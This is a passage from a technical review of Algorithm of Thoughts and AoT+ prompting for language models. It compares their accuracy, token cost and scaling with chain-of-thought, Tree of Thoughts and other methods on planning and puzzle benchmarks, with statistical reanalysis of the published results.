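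The comparison also includes LLM-Modulo, a framework that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024. In LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan and an outside program checks it. If the plan is invalid, the program sends it back to the model for another attempt. These were the results, in percent correct:

| Task | Model | CoT | AoT | AoT+ | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 | 82 |
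| | GPT-4o | 34 | 43 | 73 | 48 |
| | Claude | 43 | 66 | 82 | 19 |
| Logistics | GPT-4 | 14 | 24 | 80 | 70 |
| | GPT-4o | 16 | 34 | 70 | 56 |
| | Claude | 27 | 41 | 53 | 26 |
| List Functions | GPT-4 | 38 | 58 | 84 | 70 |
| | GPT-4o | 34 | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| | Claude | 38 | 44 | 64 | 62 |
| ACRE | GPT-4 | 28 | 46 | 72 | 52 |
| | GPT-4o | 26 | 48 | 70 | 46 |
| | Claude | 22 | 34 | 56 | 50 |

AoT+ beat CoT in all 12 rows, by 26 to 66 points, averaging 42. Plain AoT also beat CoT in every row, but by only 16 points on average. The Gemini and LLaMA models mostly gained too, though the smallest ones gained much less.

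The table does not give the number of problems in each test, so it is hard to put error margins on these scores. The List Functions and ACRE scores are all even numbers, as they would be with 50 problems per test. In that case, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of up to 10 points. Claude's 6-point gain from AoT on List Functions could then easily be due to chance, but GPT-4's 46-point gain from AoT+ could not. If the planning tests had 100 problems each, GPT-4's 10-point gain from AoT on Blocksworld would be about 1.5 standard errors, and its 47-point gain from AoT+ would be more than 7. The main evidence for plain AoT on these tasks is its consistent lead across the 12 rows, but this is weaker than it looks because the three models presumably faced the same problems.

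Sel and colleagues say AoT+ surpasses human performance on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 and Claude reached 82% with it. The human figure, 78%, comes from an earlier study by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. With 100 problems, a score of 82% would be compatible with a true rate from 73% to 88%, so it is safer to treat the two results as equal.

### How strong the baselines were

The group that invented AoT and AoT+ also ran these comparisons. It wrote the prompts for its own methods and chose how to run most of the competing ones. This is normal for a paper that introduces a method, but the group had more reason to improve its own prompts than the competing ones.

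Results from other groups give some support to the CoT baselines. The ToT paper, by a different group, reports the same 4% in the Game of 24. For planning, Sel and colleagues cite earlier results by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved about 30% of Blocksworld problems, with little or no improvement from CoT, and 14% of Logistics problems. Sel and colleagues' own CoT scores for GPT-4 are 35% and 14%. CoT's weakness on these tasks is therefore unlikely to be due to one group's prompts.

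The LLM-Modulo scores are a less reliable measure of what a checker can add. A loop that accepts any valid plan can't do worse than its own first attempt. But on Blocksworld, Claude scored 19% with LLM-Modulo and 43% with CoT. Claude's first attempts in the LLM-Modulo format must have been much worse than its CoT answers, or the software may have failed to read them. Sel and colleagues ran the framework's original code and suggest that its developers had tuned it for GPT-4. GPT-4 did equally well on Blocksworld with LLM-Modulo and AoT+. The larger gaps for other models may be due more to LLM-Modulo being poorly adapted to them than to any advantage of AoT+ over outside checking.

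Self-Refine, another competitor, has the model criticise and revise its own plan, and its prompts also contain errors. One Blocksworld exemplar begins by lifting block B off block D, although B is on the table. A feedback exemplar marks a valid plan as wrong because of a step that the plan doesn't contain. With these prompts and up to ten rounds of revision, GPT-4 scored 39%, only 4 points above CoT. Tree-Planner, which samples 25 plans, merges them into a tree and backtracks when an action fails, scored 44%, about the same as plain AoT. Correcting the prompts might have raised Self-Refine's score, but probably not by enough to close the 43-point gap with AoT+.

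The AoT+ exemplars also explain how to approach the problem, in addition to showing search and written states. In Blocksworld, they explain which blocks the model has to move and in what order to rebuild the stacks. In Logistics, they first sort the packages by whether they need to change city. The exemplars for Logistics and ACRE include little or no backtracking, so they are closer to chain of thought with written states and a good explanation than to search-style prompting. GPT-4's rise from 14% to 80% on Logistics is therefore only weak evidence that showing dead ends helped, although it is strong evidence that the prompt works.

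### Tests by other groups

Few independent tests of AoT exist, and no other group appears to have repeated the AoT+ experiments on the same four benchmarks. Xia and colleagues included AoT prompts in their experiments with thinking modes. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) compared CoT and AoT exemplars on 50 sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking solved 22% with CoT and 30% with AoT, a difference of four puzzles. Two other models did worse with either type of exemplar than with none.

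*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports gains on mathematics and multi-step questions, but these are not evidence for Algorithm of Thoughts, a different method that is also abbreviated AoT.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *GridRoute*, use the name Algorithm of Thought (AoT) for a technique that they present as their own. They asked models to find a route across a square grid without hitting obstacles. Most of their AoT prompts contain no worked example of a search. These prompts tell the model to follow a named algorithm, such as depth-first search or the standard shortest-path algorithms A* and Dijkstra's, and to return only the path. The chain-of-thought prompt also gives instructions and asks for only the path, so the models had no room to write out a search under either prompt.

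The results were mixed. The table shows how often two of the models found a route that reached the goal and avoided the obstacles:

| Model and prompt | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, CoT | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3, A* instructions | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3, depth-first instructions | 79% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT | 84% | 75% | 69% |
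| GPT-4 Turbo, A* instructions | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first instructions | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With the depth-first instructions, GPT-4 Turbo almost never returned a continuous route from start to goal, so it seems to have had trouble with the instructions themselves. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt containing a written-out run of Dijkstra's algorithm, which is closer to an AoT exemplar. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found valid routes on 74%, 74% and 67% of problems on the three grid sizes, slightly below its CoT results. DeepSeek-V3 beat its CoT results on two of the three sizes. Across all the models, CoT gave steadier results. That comparison is flawed, however, because the CoT results for the smallest and largest Qwen models are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

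The study is a reason not to expect a gain from simply naming a search algorithm in a prompt. It does not show whether other researchers could reproduce Sel and colleagues' results, because its models could not write out their attempts. The evidence for large gains from AoT and AoT+ therefore still comes mostly from the group that developed them.

### Which kinds of task gain

A gain of 3 points removes a larger share of CoT's failures when CoT already solves 86% of the problems than when it solves 4%, so the table below shows that share for each method. For AoT, it is the gain in points divided by CoT's failure rate (100 minus the CoT score). All the figures are for GPT-4.

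| Task | CoT score | Failures removed by AoT | Failures removed by AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Change | 76% | 83% | – |
| Edit Distance | 64% | 72% | – |
| Game of 24 | 4% | 70% | – |
| Mini crosswords (words) | 15.6% | 43% | – |
| List Functions | 38% | 32% | 74% |
| ACRE | 28% | 25% | 61% |
| GSM8K | 86% | 21% | – |
| Blocksworld | 35% | 15% | 72% |
| Logistics | 14% | 12% | 77% |
| StrategyQA | 82% | 11% | – |

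Apart from the two textbook problems, which the AoT prompts probably solved by tabulation, AoT helped most in the Game of 24 and the crosswords. Both offer many candidate moves, and a wrong one, such as 8 × 6 in the puzzle 8 6 4 4, can ruin everything that follows. Mistakes also show up quickly, since a wrong crossword entry tends to clash with the words that cross it, and a failed path in the Game of 24 ends on the wrong number.

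List Functions shares some of these features, because a model can propose a rule, test it on the given pairs and try another if it fails. AoT's 20-point gain there fits this pattern. AoT's similar gain on ACRE is harder to attribute to search, because ACRE mostly requires deduction. The exemplars label each object as on, off or undetermined, then use those labels to answer.

Plain AoT removed only 15% of CoT's failures in Blocksworld and 12% in Logistics, although both tasks have many possible moves and easily checked answers. In both, a solver can undo a wrong step by putting a block back where it was or driving a truck back to where it started, and the extra moves don't make the plan invalid. So neither task fits Sel and colleagues' argument that CoT is unsuited to planning because one wrong step can put the goal out of reach. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building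 the target stacks from the bottom up always works, and several of the AoT+ exemplars do this.

These planning tasks require an accurate record of where everything is. A single attempt to lift a covered block makes the whole plan invalid, however good the strategy. This would explain why plain AoT helped so little, and why adding written states and clearer explanations in AoT+ raised GPT-4's accuracy by a further 37 points on Blocksworld and 56 on Logistics.

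Search-style prompting has less opportunity to help on GSM8K and StrategyQA than on the Game of 24. Most GSM8K arithmetic problems have a fairly obvious series of steps, and GPT-4 usually found it at the first attempt. When it didn't, the question gave no target to check the total against, whereas the Game of 24 states its target in advance. StrategyQA questions also depend on facts. If the model has a fact wrong, all three of its strategies may rest on the same error, and comparing them will not expose it.

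## Cost in tokens and calls, and comparisons at equal budget

AoT costs more to run than CoT because both its exemplars and its answers are longer. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge one price for prompt tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for completion tokens, which it writes. Sel and colleagues counted both for GPT-4, along with the number of calls. These are averages per puzzle:

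| Task | Method | Calls | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Direct answer | 1 | 164 | 18 |
| | CoT | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| | Self-consistency, 100 samples | 100 | 42,100 | 4,620 |
| | ToT | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| | AoT | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |
| Mini crosswords | Direct answer | 1 | 790 | 31 |
| | CoT | 1 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| | ToT | over 200 | 96,700 | 21,800 |
| | AoT | 2 | 3,800 | 976 |

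In the Game of 24, Algorithm of Thoughts used 13 times as many input tokens as chain-of-thought prompting and almost 22 times as many output tokens, but its total of about 6,450 tokens was a third of the total for Tree of Thoughts.

Most of ToT's cost comes from rating states. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) ran ToT on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4 proposing the moves. With GPT-4 also rating the states, the run cost $159.87 and solved 76%. With the much cheaper GPT-3.5 rating them, it cost $33.53 and solved 72%. So about four-fifths of the original cost went to ratings, a step AoT leaves out.

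AoT probably generated about six times as many tokens as CoT on the crosswords, although the reported figure is higher for CoT. Each prompt has five exemplars, and each CoT exemplar is only about 120 tokens longer than a direct-answer one, so a CoT answer should take about 150 tokens. Yao and colleagues ran each crossword prompt ten times, and the 1,600 tokens reported for CoT looks like the total for ten answers.

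For AoT+, Sel and colleagues give token counts for the two planning tasks only, again with GPT-4:

| Method | Blocksworld: prompt | Completion | Total | Logistics: prompt | Completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 583 | 67 | 651 | 891 | 314 | 1,205 |
| AoT | 1,563 | 367 | 1,930 | 2,655 | 1,817 | 4,473 |
| AoT+ | 1,755 | 313 | 2,068 | 2,879 | 1,727 | 4,606 |
| LLM-Modulo | 5,956 | 497 | 6,453 | 21,201 | 1,814 | 23,015 |

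The paper lists a Logistics total of 5,606.1 tokens for AoT+, but the parts, 2,879.4 and 1,726.7, add up to 4,606.1. With the corrected total, AoT+ used 3.8 times as many tokens as CoT on Logistics and 3.2 times as many on Blocksworld. LLM-Modulo used 5.0 times as many tokens as AoT+ on Logistics and 3.1 times as many on Blocksworld, mainly because it sends the problem and the earlier attempts back to the model in every round.

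AoT+ used only slightly more tokens than plain AoT. On Blocksworld, it used 7% more tokens and reached 82% accuracy, compared with 45% for AoT. Its answers were slightly shorter, even though they also included the states. A model may waste fewer steps when the current state is written out, but the experiments did not test this.

### What the counts leave out

Someone has to write the exemplars once. This work is trivial when spread over a million puzzles but not over ten, and AoT+ reduces it by using random traces.

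The exemplars stay the same from one puzzle to the next, so a provider can store the processed prompt and charge less for reusing it, which is called prompt caching. In the Game of 24, the prompt makes up 85% of AoT's tokens. Counting both prompt and completion, an AoT answer uses 14 times as many tokens as a CoT answer. If caching made the prompt free, only the completion tokens would count, and the ratio would rise to 22. Caching therefore lowers the price of an AoT answer but makes it more expensive relative to a CoT answer.

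Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A model writes the 998 tokens of an AoT answer one after another, whereas 22 CoT chains can run at the same time and finish in roughly the time of one. But AoT avoids the repeated rounds of an outside loop. Sel and colleagues report that LLM-Modulo took more than six times as long as AoT+ on average, though internet delays may have affected this figure.

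Tokens also take more computation to produce late in a long text. In a standard transformer, attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Writing one AoT answer takes about 5.9 million such comparisons, against 0.45 million for 22 CoT chains with about the same total number of completion tokens. Attention is probably a small part of the total computation at these lengths, but it grows with the square of the text's length. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, found this growth a problem when they trained a model for competitive programming. At about 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took around four hours on 256 processors.

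The number of calls is a poor measure of cost because calls can vary widely in length. Wang and colleagues built a strategy that beat self-consistency at an equal number of calls but lost to it at an equal number of tokens. AoT makes one call to ToT's 109, which helps users who want to reduce delays or programming effort, but it still uses about a third as many tokens.

### The same budget spent on chains of thought

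One AoT answer in the Game of 24 contains as many completion tokens as 21.6 CoT answers, or about 22. Suppose a checker accepts any correct answer among the 22, and each has a 4% chance of being correct on every puzzle. The share of puzzles solved would be

1 − 0.96²² ≈ 59%

This estimate is far above the 4% for a single chain but below AoT's 71%. It is also too optimistic, because CoT's chance of success varied widely between puzzles, which is why its best-of-100 score was only 49%.

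For example, if each chain had an 8% chance of solving any puzzle in one half of the set and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 4%, but 100 chains would solve only 50% of the puzzles and 22 chains 42%. Variation between puzzles lowers the share solved for a given average chance, so the simple formula gives an upper limit.

A more realistic model lets the chance p vary smoothly from puzzle to puzzle. Wang and colleagues used a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to study majority voting. Applied to best-of-n, it gives the probability that all n chains fail on a randomly chosen puzzle as

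(β / (α + β)) × ((β + 1) / (α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + n − 1) / (α + β + n − 1))

where α and β set the shape of the curve. An average of 4% and a best-of-100 score of 49% imply α ≈ 0.22 and β ≈ 5.3. With these values, 22 chains would solve about 31% of the puzzles. Wang and colleagues' own run of 100 chains per puzzle, with a later version of GPT-4, had an average of 7.6% and a best-of-100 score of 56%, which implies about 40% for 22 chains.

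The number of chains that one AoT answer buys depends on the unit of cost. At OpenAI's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 completion tokens, an AoT answer cost about $0.22. Yao and colleagues give $0.47 for 100 CoT chains and $0.74 for ToT. Their CoT bill was low because one call can return many samples while charging for the prompt once. The table applies the simple formula and the two fitted curves to four ways of setting the budget:

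| Budget rule | CoT chains per AoT answer | Solved at 4% on every puzzle | Solved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, with the prompt counted for every chain | 14 | 44% | 26–35% |
| Completion tokens only | 22 | 59% | 31–40% |
| Dollars, at 2023 prices | 47 | 85% | 41–49% |
| All tokens, with the prompt counted once | 130 | over 99% | 52–58% |

AoT's 71% is higher than every estimate in the last column. AoT also leads without the fitted curves, since 100 chains used more than four times as many tokens as one AoT answer and solved only 49% or 56%, even with a perfect checker. The smaller gap, 15 points, is about 2.2 standard errors, and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed. Still, AoT's higher score on this game is unlikely to come merely from using more tokens, although other parts of its prompt may have contributed alongside backtracking.

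On the planning tasks, one AoT+ answer uses as many completion tokens as 4.6 CoT answers on Blocksworld and 5.5 on Logistics. GPT-4 with CoT scored 35% and 14%, so sampling that many independent chains and checking each one would solve at most 86% and 56% of problems. AoT+ scored 82% and 80%. Repeated CoT could not plausibly match AoT+ on Logistics, but it might on Blocksworld. A direct test would be easy because a program that checks plans exists for both tasks, but Sel and colleagues did not report one. The closest test of search against sampling at equal compute trained models on search traces for Sudoku and CountDown, a game similar to the Game of 24, instead of prompting them to search.

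### Experiments that fixed the budget

Wang and colleagues tested whether elaborate prompting strategies beat CoT with self-consistency when both had the same budget of calls or tokens. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and questions that combine several facts. The main comparison allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model answer and then respond to each other, used six copies and three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its answer and tries again, made up to ten attempts.

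Self-consistency beat both on four datasets and did about as well on the fifth. Debate improved little after the first round, and the answers became more alike as each copy read the others' answers. Independent samples stay varied, which helps a vote as long as the correct answer is the most common one. On questions where it wasn't, adding samples made the vote less accurate.

None of these strategies was AoT, but ToT on the Game of 24 comes closer, and there the outcome depended on the model:

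| Model and method | Final answer correct | Any answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 CoT samples | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4, ToT | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 CoT samples | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, ToT | 25% | 35% |

With GPT-4, ToT did better on both measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple sampling is better for weaker models, but their figures support this only when a checker can pick the right answer. Without a checker, GPT-3.5 also did better with ToT. When they replaced the GPT-4 ratings with random ones, ToT solved nothing, so branching was useless without some ability to tell good states from bad.

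In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate a judge must be for tree search to outperform re-ranking, which generates up to five complete programs and picks the one the judge scores highest. They had a model write database queries and short programs for arithmetic problems. To control the judge's accuracy, they gave it the correct results and then reversed its scores at random. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and better at around 90%.

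Real judges mostly fell short of this. With the best one on the Bird database task, re-ranking got 23.7% of queries right at 16 seconds each, and tree search got 21.7% right at 266 seconds each. Chen and colleagues did not equalise the budgets, so re-ranking was not tested with the extra time spent on more candidates. Much of the delay came from completing each partial program several times to estimate its value, which AoT doesn't do. AoT is more likely to share the need for an accurate judge, since a model that searches within its own text must also recognise when a path has failed.

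### Longer or parallel reasoning

The same question arises, without any exemplars, with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long line of thought before answering. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared one long trace with several shorter ones at budgets of up to about 16,000 tokens. They tested three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. They lengthened the single trace by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They sampled the shorter traces separately and took a majority vote.

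On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal 385 tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 tokens and 70.3% with about 16,000. It reached about 92% when the larger budget was split into parallel traces. Across the tests, parallel traces scored up to 22 points higher than traces forced to run long.

This is good evidence against making a small model continue after it has finished, but weaker evidence against search. An AoT exemplar stops when it reaches the goal, whereas an added "Wait" can cause a model to change a correct answer. The problems also had short numerical answers, which suit voting.

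Studies from 2026 focus more on how a system chooses among its attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models on 350 tasks, with budgets of one, two or four times that of a single answer. They counted every call toward the budget, including calls that only judged other answers. On 100 programming problems, the five models got 419 of 500 single answers right. When each model read three of its own programs and picked one, the total fell to 376, partly because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Using the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing among the same programs by running them on each problem's public examples gave 453, at 12 to 49% lower cost than using the model as a judge.

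Yang and colleagues also tried a sequential method, in which two of the models criticised and revised their own answers. On 60 mathematics problems, revision raised one model's score from 46 to 48 and lowered the other's from 31 to 30. Picking from three separate answers gave scores of 52 and 30, but cost almost twice as much as revision for the first model and more than twice as much for the second. These results don't establish that either method is better in general, and they don't involve search-style exemplars. A single answer from these models could run to 131,072 tokens, over 100 times the length of an average AoT answer.

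### When one long search is worth buying

Repeated CoT is hard to outperform when a reliable checker exists and separate attempts fail for unrelated reasons. It needs only short exemplars, and the attempts can run at the same time. The case for one long search is stronger when either condition does not hold.

Without a checker, a correct answer among 22 samples is of little use unless it also wins the vote. Asking the model to judge its own answers may not help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 recognised only 16% of its wrong answers as wrong on GSM8K, and 3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Using many more tokens can partly make up for this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write, check and refine programs in 16 parallel threads, with up to 16 rounds in each. The one answer it chose was correct as often as the underlying model produced at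 least one correct answer in 16 attempts. This took 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen plain answers of about 70,000 tokens each, a typical length in the main training runs, would have taken 1.1 million, so doing without a perfect checker took about seven times as many tokens.

A search within one text can avoid this if the model can recognise when it has succeeded. The model can do so in the Game of 24, but so can a short program. Tasks that are hard for a program to check are often hard for the model to check too, so the lack of a checker favours AoT mainly when users cannot or do not want to write one.

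Errors that recur across samples are a better reason to use search, because more samples do little for questions that a model consistently gets wrong. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) studies small models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Doubling the number of chains from 8 to 16 raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. On 23% of the questions, at most four of the eight chains agreed, and accuracy on those questions was below chance. Doubling the token limit per chain raised accuracy by 3.7 points, because more chains reached an answer before the cut-off.

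Search can help when a model keeps choosing the same bad openings, as GPT-4 did in the hard Game of 24 puzzles. With AoT, the failed openings stay in the context, so the model can try a different one. The extra tokens are worthwhile only if the model can detect the failure and produce a better move. If it can't produce one at all, as with an obscure crossword word, a longer search only uses more tokens.

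## How the gain depends on model size, family and reasoning training

Most of the results so far come from GPT-4 and models of similar strength. In the AoT paper, Sel and colleagues warned that weaker models might not gain as much, and their test of GPT-3.5 supports this. Before any extra training, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of Game of 24 puzzles with either CoT or AoT exemplars. Stronger models trained to reason may no longer need a demonstration of search.

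### Smaller and larger models

Sel and colleagues also tried AoT+ on LLaMA 3.1, a family of open models from Meta with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on three versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, called 8B, Flash and Pro in order of strength. Models in one family have similar designs and training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating size than comparing GPT-4 with Claude does. These were the scores, in percent:

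| Task | Prompt | LLaMA 8B | LLaMA 70B | LLaMA 405B | Gemini 8B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | CoT | 4 | 6 | 25 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| | AoT | 3 | 17 | 35 | 8 | 23 | 25 |
| | AoT+ | 5 | 52 | 77 | 27 | 39 | 46 |
| Logistics | CoT | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| | AoT | 5 | 13 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| | AoT+ | 14 | 71 | 75 | 19 | 24 | 57 |
| List Functions | CoT | 4 | 18 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 32 |
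| | AoT | 14 | 36 | 42 | 28 | 32 | 54 |
| | AoT+ | 28 | 62 | 68 | 38 | 56 | 68 |
| ACRE | CoT | 8 | 14 | 26 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| | AoT | 8 | 20 | 42 | 18 | 26 | 38 |
| | AoT+ | 20 | 42 | 68 | 30 | 36 | 58 |

Within both families, the average gain rises with size. The next table averages the four tasks and adds the three models from the main AoT+ comparison:

| Model | CoT score | Points gained with AoT | Points gained with AoT+ |
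|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| LLaMA 70B | 11 | 10 | 46 |
| LLaMA 405B | 21 | 17 | 51 |
| Gemini 8B | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| Gemini Flash | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini Pro | 19 | 16 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 15 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 19 | 43 |
| Claude | 33 | 14 | 31 |

Sel and colleagues describe the larger gains in larger models as an emergent ability for planning. "Emergent" usually describes an ability that small models lack and that appears fairly abruptly above some size. The LLaMA scores on Blocksworld with AoT+ are not far from a steady rise with each doubling of size, although AoT+ took the 8B model from 4% to only 5% and the 70B model from 6% to 52%. With AoT+, the largest model scored 72 points higher than the smallest, and 47 of those points (65%) lie between 8B and 70B. Size also grows more in that step, roughly ninefold compared with sixfold from 70B to the largest model. If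 accuracy rose by the same amount with every doubling, 55% of the difference would lie between 8B and 70B.

The jump comes at different model sizes on the other tasks. On Logistics, 57 of the 61 points come between 8B and 70B, and the largest model adds only 4. On ACRE, more than half of the rise comes after 70B. Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

Scoring whole plans also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a plan counts only if every action in it is right. If errors are independent, success rates of 5%, 52% and 77% on a 12-action plan correspond to 78%, 95% and 98% accuracy per action. A gradual improvement in single actions can therefore look like a new ability.

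Even the smallest models have some of this ability. Gemini 8B gained 19 points on Blocksworld with AoT+, and LLaMA 8B gained 24 points on List Functions. If the tests had 100 and 50 problems respectively, both gains are about 3.5 standard errors. The data support only the weaker claim that larger models benefit more from the same exemplars.

Size and general strength only partly explain the gain. Gemini 8B and LLaMA 70B had the same average CoT score, but LLaMA 70B gained more than twice as much from AoT+. Claude had the highest average CoT score but gained less than LLaMA 70B. It had room to gain more, since it averaged 64% with AoT+ and GPT-4 averaged 80%. Some models may follow this style of exemplar better than others, perhaps because their developers trained them differently to use examples.

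Gemini Pro's score of 4% on Blocksworld with CoT exemplars is probably misleadingly low. Flash, the weaker model, solved 16%. With 100 problems, the difference would be almost 3 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Pro also scored 4% with Self-Refine and 0% with LLM-Modulo, but 31% with Tree-Planner, which used the same prompt as Self-Refine to generate its plans. So Pro could write usable actions, and the checking program may have rejected many of its plans because of their format. If Pro can really solve at least as many problems with CoT as Flash, it gained at most 30 points from AoT+ on Blocksworld, rather than the measured 42.

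### Three model families on the Game of 24

The gain from plain AoT on the Game of 24 varied somewhat between models from different developers, according to Sel and colleagues:

| Model | Direct answer | Self-consistency | AoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 9% | 71% |
| Claude 3 | 6% | 9% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | – | 55% |

The team had no API access to Gemini at the time, so it has no self-consistency result. Gemini's direct score is a reasonable substitute for a CoT score, because GPT-4 did no better on this game with CoT than with direct answers. By that measure, the three models gained between 49 and 64 points. Gemini's AoT score is 16 points, or 2.4 standard errors, below GPT-4's, so the prompt probably worked less well for Gemini.

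GPT-3.5, by contrast, gained nothing, which is the clearest sign that AoT requires a minimum level of skill. An AoT answer contains dozens of sums, and the model has to get nearly all of them right, notice when one equals 24, and assemble the expression. If a model can't do this reliably, the exemplars make its answer longer without improving it. This fits the earlier calculations in which a search with a poor judge does no better than a single chain.

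### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing an old model with a newer reasoning model mixes the effect of reasoning with everything else that changed between them. Xia and colleagues avoided some of this by testing two models whose thinking mode users can switch off, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Both modes use the same weights, so the experiment tests the use of long reasoning but can't remove the effects of the training behind it.

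The experiments used 100 instances of each of four tasks, at the highest difficulty level. In Vertex Cover, the model has to pick a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. In 3-Dimensional Matching, it has to choose triples that don't share any members. Trip Planning requires a route through ten cities that fits fixed dates and uses only direct flights. Meeting Planning requires a schedule of meetings with people in different places.

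Each model received one of three prompts. The direct prompt for Trip Planning had five solved trips without reasoning. The CoT and AoT prompts each had one solved trip with its reasoning.

Without thinking, the models failed almost everything. Xia and colleagues tried every prompt with a single answer, with the best of three answers, and with a round of self-criticism, and no score in any of these settings was above 9%. On Trip Planning, Claude solved 2 of 100 problems with the CoT exemplar and 3 with the AoT exemplar. With thinking on, the number solved out of 100 was as follows:

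| Model | Task | Direct | CoT | AoT | AoT's lead over CoT, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Trip Planning | 4 | 26 | 40 | 2.1 |
| | Meeting Planning | 1 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| | Vertex Cover | 2 | 21 | 31 | 1.6 |
| | 3-Dimensional Matching | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 | Trip Planning | 0 | 24 | 30 | 1.0 |
| | Meeting Planning | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| | Vertex Cover | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
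| | 3-Dimensional Matching | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Xia and colleagues summarise the results as an improvement of up to 30 times. The absolute scores are more informative, because the starting score was about 1% and one more problem solved at baseline would halve that ratio.

On Trip Planning, the CoT exemplar accounted for most of the gain, with 22 of Claude's 36 points and 24 of Qwen3's 30. It also accounted for most of Claude's gain on Vertex Cover. On Meeting Planning and 3-Dimensional Matching, Claude gained more from the switch from CoT to AoT. Over all four tasks, Claude solved 8 problems with the direct prompt, 57 with CoT and 106 with AoT, so each step added 49 problems.

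The first step may come as much from a better explanation of the task as from step-by-step reasoning. The solved trip fits 21 days of required stays in six cities into 16 days, because each of the five travel days counts for both the city the traveller leaves and the one they reach. The CoT and AoT prompts give this rule, list every flight with its direction, and define what a state of the search contains. With the direct prompt, the model has to infer the rule from the five solutions.

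None of this explains the second step, because both exemplars contain these explanations. The CoT exemplar then reaches the solution in six steps, each with a check against the calendar. The AoT exemplar has the same six steps plus 15 rejected ones. It first tries starting in Riga, finds that all five onward flights conflict with a fixed date, and goes back to start in Edinburgh instead. The comparison is therefore cleaner than those in the AoT+ paper, where the exemplars differed in more ways. However, the AoT exemplar is still longer, and each of its 15 rejections shows how to test a city against the fixed dates, which could help even a model that never backtracks.

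No single Trip Planning result is strong evidence that AoT improves on CoT, since AoT's lead is about 2 standard errors with Claude and only 1 with Qwen3. Across all four tasks combined, AoT solves 49 more of the 400 problems than CoT with Claude, a lead of 4.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck in the choice of problems. With Qwen3, AoT solves 14 more, a lead of 1.9 standard errors.

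These errors don't account for chance differences in how the exemplars were written. Each prompt had one solved trip, and a different author or trip might shift either score by several points. The results also omit token counts, so a longer search may have used more tokens. Scoring on the two planning tasks required an exact match with a reference plan, so any other valid plan would count as a failure. This generally lowers scores, but not necessarily by the same amount under each prompt.

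With thinking off, both prompts scored near zero, so their scores could not differ much. These figures therefore don't show that thinking makes search exemplars more useful in general. GPT-4, which had no thinking mode, gained far more from AoT on the easier Game of 24.

### Reasoning models without search exemplars

Later reasoning models plan well even when the prompt shows no search. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains. The prompt contained a formal description of the problem, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. The examples showed only the finished plans. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

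For comparison, they ran specialised planning programs for up to 30 minutes per problem. They also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, so that a model couldn't rely on words such as "stack" or "truck". The last two columns of the table count problems solved over all eight domains:

| System | Blocksworld (of 45) | Sokoban (of 45) | All domains (of 360) | All domains, random names |
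|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 10 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 15 | 205 | 152 |
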